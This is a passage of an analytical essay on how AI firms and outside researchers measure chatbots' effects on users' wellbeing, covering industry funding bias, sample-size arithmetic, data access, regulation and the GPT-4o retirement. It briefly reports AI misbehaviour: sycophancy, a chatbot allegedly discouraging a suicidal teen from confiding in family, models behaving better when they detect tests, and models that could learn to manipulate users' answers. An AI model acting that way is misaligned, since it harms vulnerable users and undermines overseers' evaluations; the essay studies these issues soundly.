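Company staff also often help to write the papers. OpenAI's economists wrote the ChatGPT usage paper with one outside academic, OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper on the four-week trial with MIT researchers, and Anthropic staff co-wrote the disempowerment study. Outside co-authors can insist on better methods and on reporting awkward results. In the trial, for example, Phang and colleagues calculated each participant's mix of topics before averaging across participants, so that the most talkative people didn't dominate the figures. Still, an academic who wants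 the next dataset has a reason to stay on good terms with the firm.

OpenAI published its distress estimates two months after the Raine lawsuit, in the same announcement as the improved model. Readers therefore learned of the problem and the company's solution together, and had no earlier figures for comparison. The timing may be innocent, since the company had to build the classifiers before it could count anything. The 15% figure remains unpublished.

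Finally, a firm chooses which results to emphasise. In its 2025 summary, Anthropic says that people become more positive during emotional conversations, "suggesting Claude doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns". Its researchers compared the tone of each user's first three messages with that of the last three. But, as Anthropic says in a footnote, people often start by describing a problem and then discuss it more neutrally, so the tone could improve even if nobody felt better.

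### Industry funding in medicine

Medical researchers have studied these effects for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable conclusion. If 50 in 100 of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would.

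The sponsored studies weren't generally worse on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups. The difference may have come from choices those measures don't capture, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Chatbot studies can have the same problem, because a careful count of messages can still give a poor estimate of how many people are in trouble.

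Companies can also leave results unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) checked 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published in line with the FDA's view. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive.

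Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because companies had to give the FDA their results. AI firms have no general duty to register their internal studies of users' wellbeing, so nobody can do the same calculation for chatbots. The bias may not be equally large, because a count of topics, unlike a drug trial, has no simple positive or negative result.

### Meta's internal research

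Meta, which owns Instagram, is a closer comparison. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal published internal company slides, including one about Instagram that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company, then called Facebook, replied that the figure applied only to girls who already struggled with body image. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram had made it better than said it had made it worse. Both sides were describing the same research, which couldn't establish what Instagram had caused because it relied on teenagers' own impressions.

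*Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Reuters, 2025) described a 2020 project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to lawyers for the school districts suing Meta, the company ended the project and blamed the findings on negative media coverage, although some staff thought the findings were valid. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed.

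Meta's objection has some merit, because people who give up a product know they have done so. The ChatGPT deactivation experiment has the same weakness. But Meta could have published the result with that criticism and let others judge. If the lawyers' account is right, outsiders did not learn of the experiment for five years.

Meta has also let unwelcome results be published. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with the company on *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election felt 0.06 standard deviations (SD) better than people who gave it up for one week. For Instagram, the difference was 0.04 SD. At other times Meta has cut off independent researchers' access, as Masiello (2025) notes in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*.

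### What the firms can say in reply

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several findings that make their products look bad. OpenAI co-wrote the trial in which heavier users fared worse. Anthropic reported that some users felt less capable after six months, and that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality. A firm that only wanted good publicity would have left these out. But outsiders can't tell what else the two firms might have found and not published.

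Privacy is also an obstacle, because chatbot records can include other people's conversations. Among the users in the New York Times article were a man who gives Claude transcripts of his dates and a psychotherapist who gives ChatGPT transcripts of sessions with clients. The people he dated and the therapist's clients may never have agreed to share those conversations with anyone else, and removing names might not hide who they are. Masiello, whose consultancy advises AI companies, is therefore too optimistic in arguing that chatbot records should be easier to study than social media because they involve only one person.

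Firms also have legal reasons to be careful about measuring harm and publishing the results. Anyone suing OpenAI can quote its estimate that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. A company that never makes such an estimate has none to disclose, and Meta's experience may have taught other firms that internal research can end up in court. Penalising only the firms that look for harm would give them more reason not to look. This is a reason to require all firms to look, but it doesn't justify keeping the results secret.

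OpenAI's stake in the result doesn't make its figure false. The university researchers who ran the ChatGPT deactivation experiment put relationships and personal reflection at 3.2% of the conversations they collected, which is close enough to suggest that OpenAI's 1.9% was an honest count within a narrow category. An exact match would be surprising, because the researchers studied regular American users a year or more after OpenAI took its sample.

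## Can outside researchers get the evidence without the firms?

Outside researchers can measure how a chatbot affects the average user without the firm's help, as they did in the ChatGPT deactivation experiment. They have much more trouble detecting effects smaller than about 0.10 SD, or studying the few people who depend on a chatbot most. AI firms already have the users and records to do both. Regulators in the United States and the European Union can now demand some of those records, but researchers had not received any data this way by December 2026.

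### How many people a study needs

Small effects take a lot of people to detect. Rearranging the earlier formula for the smallest detectable difference gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d SD:

15.7 / d²

The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5% threshold, and adding 0.84 gives a real effect of size d a four-in-five chance of passing that test. Because the formula divides by d², detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting 0.03 SD takes about 17,400.

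Researchers can recruit fewer people if they survey each person more than once. Some people are much lonelier than others for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and adjusting for each person's starting score removes much of that variation. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the study needs (1 − r²) times as many people, which is 36% when r is 0.8. Averaging several follow-up surveys also reduces the effect of good and bad days. With four follow-ups and a correlation of 0.8 between any two surveys, the study needs 21% as many people.

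| Effect (SD) | People per group, final scores only | Using starting scores | Using starting scores and four follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 560 | 330 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,300 | 1,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 6,300 | 3,700 |

The deactivation experiment used several rounds of surveys, which helps explain how it could detect 0.10 SD with 625 people. But each additional survey helps less than the one before. Even with unlimited surveys, detecting a 0.03 SD effect would take about 2,800 people per group. Repeated surveys also help less if an effect takes months to build up, because the early ones come before much has changed.

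Effects this small could still matter, because which version of a chatbot people use probably affects them less than whether they have one at all. Even giving up Instagram improved people's emotional state by only 0.04 standard deviations.

University researchers usually have to recruit and pay every participant. At the rates the deactivation experiment offered, the bonuses alone would cost about $48,000 for a study that could detect an effect of 0.10 SD and $540,000 for one that could detect 0.03 SD, assuming the analysis uses participants' starting scores.

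A firm running an A/B test doesn't have to recruit or pay participants, and it automatically records what users do. Two groups of 17,400 would together make up about one in 34,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. To measure loneliness, OpenAI would also need users to answer a questionnaire. If 2% of users answered a pop-up, the company would have to show it to 1.74 million people, about 0.15% of its weekly users, to fill both groups. The comparison could be biased if one version made lonely people more likely to answer. But the method is practical, and OpenAI has already surveyed more than 4,000 users through a pop-up.

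Firms can also find rare types of users much more easily than outsiders can. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The deactivation team screened 7,900 people, who at that rate would include about 12 such users. A trial would need about 126 of them to detect even a fairly large effect of 0.30 SD, so outsiders would have to screen about 84,000 people. OpenAI could find them with its classifiers, although some users would object to an invitation based on what they had told a chatbot.

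### What outsiders can collect themselves

Paid panels such as Prolific have supplied participants for some of the best independent research, including the surveys of Character.AI users. With a panel, researchers can choose their own questions and ask about friends, family and work. They don't always need a firm's product, either. The UK trials of warm and cold chatbots used an open model that the researchers had altered. Panels are less useful for following people over long periods because many members leave, as the Stanford team found when it tried to survey its Character.AI users again. People who spend six hours a day with a companion chatbot may also have little interest in filling in surveys, so panels could miss them.

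Some researchers also ask participants to donate their chat histories, so they can compare what people talked about with their wellbeing scores. But only 237 of the 1,131 people in the first Stanford survey donated theirs, and the link between heavier use and higher wellbeing found in the full sample didn't appear in this group. The group may have been too small to show the link, or people willing to share their chats may differ from everyone else.

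Usage records can also show where people's own accounts are wrong or incomplete. Two weeks after the break in the deactivation experiment ended, the longer-break group still reported less AI use than the comparison group, but ChatGPT records from 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups.

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that wants firms to share more data, notes that collecting donated chats takes a lot of time and money. It imagines a tool that would let people donate their chats privately at the push of a button. Such a tool would make large studies cheaper, but people with the most distressing or embarrassing conversations might still choose not to donate them.

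Researchers can also use public collections of conversations such as WildChat, which is free and includes the full text. Many of its conversations are with obsolete models, and the Center for Humane Technology warns that it's hard to know exactly where they came from or why people shared them. Researchers can see how a chatbot replied to a lonely person, but not whether that person was less lonely a month later.

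Other researchers have one AI play the user in a conversation with another. This is a cheap way to test whether a chatbot flatters people or tries to stop them leaving, but it can't show whether using the chatbot makes people lose touch with friends. Leading models are also increasingly able to detect when a conversation is a test, and may behave better as a result.

### Court cases and a bankruptcy

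Lawsuits can reveal conversations that neither the user nor the firm would have published. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the Raine family's lawyers, says Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months. According to the court filings, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as he did and discouraged him from talking to his family. The percentage of users in distress each week can't show how one person's relationship with a chatbot changes over months.

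But lawyers choose which messages to quote, and families usually sue after serious harm. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, counts at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies in the United States, but we can learn little from even that many cases about how chatbots affect most users.

Character.AI's bankruptcy could transfer far more conversations to a new owner. The company argues that its privacy policy allows it to sell user data with its other assets, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. In December, Futurism's Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general opposed the company's plan to sell the account data and chat logs of about 21 million users, at least 2.1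 million of them minors.

The Stanford researchers had to ask each user for permission to study their chats, but a buyer might get millions of people's chats without asking any of them, so the states have good reason to object. A buyer would also have no obvious reason to publish anything it learned about users' wellbeing.

### What Anthropic let outsiders study

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of how people use Claude. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

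Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May without seeing any transcripts. The researchers wrote questions, such as what task the user was working on. Claude answered them for every conversation, and Anthropic's software grouped similar answers into categories. Claude then described each category. The researchers received only these descriptions and the number of conversations in each category. The software left out categories with too few people or conversations.

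Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how much control the company kept. It chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and checked the proposed questions for legal and privacy risks. Staff also read every category description before sharing it with the researchers. The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic says it asked for some corrections to the researchers' descriptions of its method but left the conclusions to them.

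| Research group | Product studied | Categories redacted or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Anthropic says it withheld only those misuse categories that showed how users got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a brief reason each time. These omissions probably matter little for research on wellbeing.

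However, the Oxford figures don't count a larger removal of data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Anthropic may well have been right, but the Oxford researchers, who were studying how people feel while using Claude, couldn't read the conversations to check.

Badly worded questions were a known risk. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside researchers couldn't do this with Claude conversations because each attempt would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead. WildChat has more casual and creative conversations than Claude, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to Anthropic's data.

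The early findings are mostly about how people work with Claude. Stanford found that over half of conversations involved handing Claude a task that affected other people or was hard to undo. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. METR is studying how much time Claude Code saves.

In Oxford's early results, which come closest to measuring wellbeing, users tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. But Claude rated both its own warmth and the user's mood from the same text, which could make the link look stronger than it was. Cheerful users may also prompt warmer replies.

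None of the three studies could measure wellbeing itself, because nobody asked the users how their lives were going. Each study also used its own random sample of conversations, so the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one month to the next.

Anthropic also advises against using the categories to estimate how common a harm is. When asked what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will usually find something, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". When Anthropic first tested the system on conversation topics, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their category. In a sample of 250,000, that would be 7,500 conversations. At the rate Anthropic reported for Claude, 1 in 1,300, about 190 conversations in the same sample would show a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Errors could be more common on questions about users' emotions, because the original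 test didn't cover them.

The pilot was more successful at protecting privacy. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. This suggests firms can safely share at least this kind of summary. The Imperial test didn't cover following the same people for months, which would be riskier.

The Center for Humane Technology objects that partnerships like this depend on personal contacts and a company's goodwill, so researchers may hesitate to publish unflattering results. It prefers something like Sentinel, a system run by the US Food and Drug Administration that lets researchers send questions to hospitals and insurers and get answers without seeing patients' records. Anthropic's pilot worked in much the same way, but the company itself decided who could ask questions about Claude.

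Anthropic combined usage data with questionnaires in its own survey of Claude users' wellbeing. It could also let an outside team do this, with users' consent, using validated questions and following people for longer.

### Are the firms' grants enough?

OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered money to outside researchers. OpenAI announced a grant programme in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), and Anthropic launched its own in 2026. Vota's *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (2026) gives the typical size of Anthropic's grants.

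| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Total funding | Up to $2 million | $5 million |
| Size of each grant | $5,000 to $100,000 | Typically $500,000 to $1.5 million |
| Deadline | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| What it funds | Research on AI and mental health | Open-source tests of how models affect users |

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) argue that OpenAI's programme will help its reputation more than it helps science. They use "grantwashing" to mean giving researchers too little money while withholding the data they need. The median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times OpenAI's maximum grant. They also point to Meta, which gave six scientists studying Instagram $50,000 each in 2019. According to a court ruling they cite, Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing the company's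 own researchers to change their work to limit its legal liability.

Matias and Epps say that underfunded studies inevitably give inconclusive results, but this depends on the size of the effect. At the deactivation experiment's rates, $100,000 would cover the bonuses for about 1,170 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.07 SD if the analysis adjusts for starting scores. A $5,000 grant would cover 58 people per group, and that study would probably miss effects below about 0.31 SD. Salaries would also use up much of either grant. OpenAI's largest grants could therefore support a useful trial if the researchers had other funding, but its smallest couldn't support one able to detect effects on loneliness of the size found so far.

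Small grants can also pay for useful work that doesn't need a trial. OpenAI suggests, for example, studying the slang people use for mental health problems, which classifiers may miss. The programme attracted more than 1,000 applications, so plenty of researchers seem to have ideas and need money.

Waiting for public funding has a drawback too. The University of Cambridge describes a report in *Science* in which Matias himself and Amy Orben warn that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account. A grant that arrives within a few months can at least pay for research on a chatbot while people still use it.

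The case for OpenAI's grants would be stronger if someone else had chosen the winners. A panel of its own researchers and experts reviewed the applications, and the company asked for results that could inform its safety work. A researcher who wanted to test whether ChatGPT displaces friendships might reasonably doubt that the panel would choose the project. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that technology companies may interfere with research as tobacco and asbestos companies did. That history is a reason to insist on independent review, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's panel chose badly.

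Taking a firm's money can also make research harder. Matias and Epps say that grieving families who blame a technology firm for a death have refused to talk to scientists who accept funding from that firm. Researchers who need to interview those families may have to turn down the grants, however few conditions come with them.

Anthropic's programme avoids some of these problems. Its typical grants are about as large as, or larger than, those from the National Institute of Mental Health. Vota reports that Anthropic won't veto or delay findings and that researchers must disclose the funding. But the programme gives researchers access to Anthropic's models rather than its users' records, and it pays for tests of how models reply. Such a test could show that Claude encourages emotional dependence in a simulated conversation, but not how many users have become dependent.

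Matias and Epps want AI firms to spend 3% to 5% of their research budgets on independent safety science. They take the idea from Alondra Nelson, who points out that the Human Genome Project set aside a similar share for research on ethical, legal and social questions. Their proposal would probably provide far more money than current grants do. But firms could still avoid awkward questions if they chose the projects, and researchers would still need access to users or their records.

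### What regulators can demand

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the owner of Character.AI, but not Anthropic or the maker of Replika. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defines a companion product broadly enough to include assistants such as ChatGPT. The companies must provide their plans to make people chat longer or more often, any research on harms or engagement (including A/B tests), and their reasons for rejecting safeguards.

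The order could reveal much more about heavy users than firms have published. It requires the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of daily minutes for each age group. The 95th percentile would show, for example, whether one teenage user in twenty spent more than four hours a day with a chatbot.

The FTC can obtain only what the companies have measured, so it won't get loneliness scores from a firm that never asked its users about loneliness. It will also report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously. The public may therefore learn that some firms found harm in their A/B tests without learning which ones.

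In June 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that data was arriving and that he expected to publish the report in 2027. Such studies usually take about five years, but he wanted to finish before the industry had changed too much. The FTC is separately investigating the risks that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. That investigation follows cyberattacks by AI agents, so it may produce little evidence about wellbeing.

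The EU's Digital Services Act could give researchers direct access to data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a term for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. It will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*, written before the decision, explains that researchers vetted by regulators could request information about risks to society and what OpenAI does about them. They might also be able to ask about its models or how it trains them.

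It isn't yet clear how many emotional conversations these duties will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. If regulators interpret the rules narrowly, researchers could get data about people asking ChatGPT for train times but not about someone telling it about an argument with their husband. Companion apps may be too small for the duties to apply at all. Character.AI, for example, has 20 million monthly users worldwide, fewer than half the number a service needs in the EU alone to be covered.

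Sixteen US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS. These laws mostly aim to prevent harms such as emotional dependence and self-harm. JCOTS recommends that Virginia also require firms to disclose more, because a lack of public data delayed action on social media and because voluntary promises did little to prevent harm.

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish data from these reports, but the numbers will be hard to interpret. If a firm's referrals doubled, twice as many of its users might have been suicidal, or its chatbot might have become better at detecting them.

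## Which evidence should guide product and training decisions?

Ratings are good enough for decisions about things users can judge immediately, such as whether a reply is clear. When an update could change how much people see their friends, or how the chatbot treats someone in a crisis, a firm needs evidence that takes longer to gather. Sometimes it also needs someone with the authority to stop a launch. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about what a firm should do, because they disagree about whose judgement of a user's life should count.

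### Adults' own choices

OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* gives one answer, "Treat our adult users like adults", which it explains as extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. For example, ChatGPT doesn't flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks.

The best argument for this view is that users know things about their lives that a firm can't measure. A nurse who talks to a companion chatbot at 4 a.m. knows whether she has anyone else to talk to at that hour. She may also accept being slightly lonelier this year because the chatbot is helping her pass an exam. A firm that overrules her for her own good is being paternalistic, and it knows much less about her than a relative or a doctor would.

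But firms also record choices that people wouldn't defend. In the two-selves model, someone can be right to open a chatbot and still stay too long. Defenders of choice can reply that firms should make it easier for users to leave, set limits or turn down the chatbot's warmth, and let them decide. That works for problems users can see, but nobody can feel that a product has made them 0.03 SD lonelier. Users can't take that effect into account unless someone measures it and tells them.

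### Measured wellbeing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a different test. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that the company would be proud if people's "life satisfaction is increasing over years", even if they relied on ChatGPT a lot. He said it would be bad if people thought they felt better after talking to it but were unknowingly moving away from their longer-term wellbeing. This test counts a heavy user who is thriving as a success and a satisfied user who is slowly losing touch with friends as a failure, a difference that ratings don't measure.

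One objection is that wellbeing scales are noisy, since the same person may answer "often" on Monday and "sometimes" on Thursday. Random noise like this mostly makes studies more expensive. If a fifth of the variation in scores is noise, a study needs about 25% more people to estimate the average as accurately as it would with a perfect scale. Bias is harder to fix, because a larger study will have the same bias. The choice of scale also matters, so a firm should name its main measure before it sees the results.

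A firm can't avoid judging how its users should live, even if there are doubts about whether it should. It makes such a judgement whenever it sets a default personality or decides how much a thumbs-up should count in training. Acting on loneliness scores is also a judgement, because it assumes that company is good for people, and a novelist who wants six quiet months may disagree. The firm can use wellbeing results to choose the defaults and let adults change them. The case for acting on those results is much weaker when the firm removes something altogether, because users can't reverse the decision.

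### What users endorse on reflection

A third view is that firms should give people what they would want if they knew the facts and had thought it over. Anthropic takes something like this view in the January 2026 version of its published account of how Claude should behave, which accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Altman has also leaned this way. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that treating adults like adults will sometimes mean "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces a fuller text of his post, in which he adds that it is bad if someone wants to use ChatGPT less and feels unable to.

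This view respects the novelist's choice, which she would stand by, and also helps the person who wants to stop but can't. Its weakness is that a firm can easily substitute its own opinion for "what they really want". The firm could ask users instead of guessing, but their answers have limits too. Some Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still approved of the conversations. Using a product can also change what people want. In the UK trials, four weeks with a warm chatbot left people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, so a firm that surveyed them afterwards would be asking people its product had already influenced.

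A firm could reduce this problem by asking new users how they would like to be using the chatbot in six months, then asking them again at that point. If someone hoped for help with Spanish and now talks to the chatbot for three hours a night, the firm would know that their use had changed. It could then ask whether they were happy about the change, since they may have discovered something they enjoy.

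### Limits that protect a few

Some people would set limits on harm to vulnerable users whatever the average shows. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, takes this approach when it rates products for children. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) treats five severe harms as "Red Lines", each with a 95% threshold. The institute judged ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s even though some protections, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play, worked.

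In an average, a tiny benefit to millions of people can outweigh a catastrophe for a few. The other approaches also work badly for the people most at risk. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode can't choose well between chatbots, is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, and can't easily step back and reflect.

The main objection is that a product with over a billion users will hurt someone whatever the firm does. A rule against any harm would block almost every update, including those that replace a more dangerous version. Protections can also be a nuisance to users who don't need them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Someone grieving for a parent might find this insulting. The best reply is to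 set the limit as a rate of harm, compare each update with the version people already have, and keep each protection as narrow as possible.

### One update, four answers

Suppose a firm with 1.2 billion weekly users tests an update that improves approval ratings slightly and has three other effects:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Return rate rises by 1% | If half of users came back the next day before, 6 million more now do |
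| Loneliness rises by 0.03 SD | About 18 people in 100 raise one answer on an eight-question scale by one step |
| A mental health crisis gets worse for 3 in every 100,000 users | 36,000 people |

Someone who trusts adults' choices would probably launch it. They might first want to know why more people came back, since either better answers or a teasing remark at the end of each chat could produce the extra 6 million. They might also insist that the firm tell users about the loneliness result and let them keep the old version.

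Someone who relies on measured wellbeing would hold the update back unless other scores had improved enough to compensate. But the loneliness figure is less certain than it looks, because a trial with 17,400 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 0.02 SD. The real effect could be 0.01 SD, which hardly matters for any one person, or 0.05 SD, which is about half the effect in the deactivation experiment.

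The firm could find out what users endorse by telling a random sample what the trial found and asking which version they would keep. If 80% chose the new one, that would be a good reason to offer it. But their answers can't settle what to do about the crisis result, because most of them have never been in a crisis, and those who have might answer differently when calm than they would during one.

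People who put the vulnerable minority first would stop the launch because of the 36,000. But once the firm had fixed that problem, they would not particularly object to a version that made everyone else slightly lonelier. Their view rules out some versions but doesn't show which of the rest is best.

Stopping this launch seems right. A 1% rise in the return rate doesn't in itself benefit users, and a few weeks' delay would do them little harm. Updates often bundle several changes, as ChatGPT's did in April 2025, so the firm may be able to find the harmful one and release the rest. Launching could be right if the update also stopped the chatbot giving equally harmful medical advice to 30 in every 100,000 users, because holding it back would then hurt ten times as many people as launching it.

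### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a version of this dispute over GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when the company removed it on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models offered more of the warmth and creative help its fans had asked for.

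The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity because most users couldn't choose it. If about one user in twelve was paying, as in December 2026, roughly 1% of those who could choose it did. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number at about 100,000 people. But that assumes 100 million daily users, and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users the previous October, so the true number may have been several times higher.

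OpenAI restored GPT-4o because of complaints and later retired it because of low usage. Usage couldn't have shown much about preference in August, because GPT-4o had been the default and many people had never deliberately chosen it. By February, people had to select it, so usage was a better measure of how many preferred it. Neither complaints nor usage showed how those people were doing.

Only some of the protesters were grieving for a companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% users' rights, and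 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, so both studies describe the most committed users.

If adults' choices should guide these decisions, OpenAI had a strong reason to keep the model for those who wanted it. One user in Lai's study wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and another compared the company to a "tyrant parent". Posts that mentioned losing a choice were almost twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (28% against 15%). This is partly because the two subjects overlap, but the difference suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by giving more notice in August. Still, respecting people's choices doesn't oblige a firm to run an old model forever.

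OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from almost all of its users on the same day. To learn how losing the model affected their wellbeing, the company could have withdrawn it from a randomly chosen half of them in February and from the rest in May, and surveyed both halves throughout. With 50,000 people in each half and a tenth of them answering, it could have detected an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. This would have been a deactivation experiment on strongly attached users, whom outside researchers struggle to find. The April answers would have been more useful than those from the first week, which would mostly have reflected grief.

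It is harder to tell what these users would endorse on reflection. They had six months to try GPT-5 and its successors, and many still preferred GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. That may be true of some users, but people also campaign to keep a good doctor. A survey several months after the retirement could have asked whether they still wanted the model back. A "no" wouldn't prove that GPT-4o had been bad for them, though, because people also get over losing good things.

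Keeping GPT-4o and retiring it could both harm vulnerable people. OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But the psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help people who are socially excluded or neurodivergent, and that some would grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. To protect both groups, OpenAI would have had to retire the model more gradually and support those who took it badly. Some of them may have lost its replacement too. OpenAI said it had shaped two models around their feedback, and one of these, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT 26 days after GPT-4o, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

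Retiring GPT-4o was defensible on safety grounds, but its small share of users was a poor reason to retire it, because the greatest benefits and the worst harms of a warm, agreeable model are both likely to fall on a small group.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

The choice of evidence should depend on how soon an effect appears, whether users can notice it, and how bad a mistake would be, because none of the four views works for every decision.

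| Decision | Evidence that should settle it |
|---|---|
| Layout, speed, clarity, following instructions | Immediate ratings and ordinary A/B tests |
| Advice on work and relationships, teaching, how agreeable the chatbot is | Ratings collected weeks later, follow-up surveys, and checks on facts or skills |
| Voice, memory and companion features, and how much ratings count in training | A randomised trial lasting months, with wellbeing outcomes |
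| Replies to people in crisis, and products for children | Tests designed by experts who can stop a launch |

Immediate ratings are most reliable when the user can see the whole result and is the only person it affects. Judging by the UK trials, they are also better at predicting whether a chatbot will stay useful than whether it will stay appealing.

To evaluate advice, a firm could pick conversations at random and ask the users a month later how things turned out. It should select users this way, and perhaps pay them, because volunteers may be unusually pleased or angry. It could then train a preference model on the original replies paired with the later ratings. This would produce far fewer ratings than thumbs-up clicks do, but a few thousand would be enough to show whether the clicks were misleading. The firm would still have to check facts separately, and it would need to test students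 without the chatbot to find out whether a chatbot tutor works.

A wellbeing trial for every small change would be impractical. If an update made people 0.005 SD lonelier, detecting it would take about 628,000 people in each group. Ten such updates would add up to 0.05 SD, which would take only about 6,300 people per group to detect. A firm could therefore keep a random group of users on the old personality for six months, give them only the safety fixes, and then compare them with everyone else.

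Trial results can't replace the reward signal. If someone is lonelier in June than in January, their score doesn't show which of the 3,000 replies in between the firm should have penalised. A trial can still show whether giving less weight to users' ratings produces a model that is better for them. If the firm trained directly on wellbeing scores, the model might learn to talk people into giving cheerful answers. According to Kellogg, Altman's post suggests that ChatGPT could talk to users to find out how they are doing. That would be cheap, but people may not be frank with the chatbot they are assessing. A separate questionnaire would be safer.

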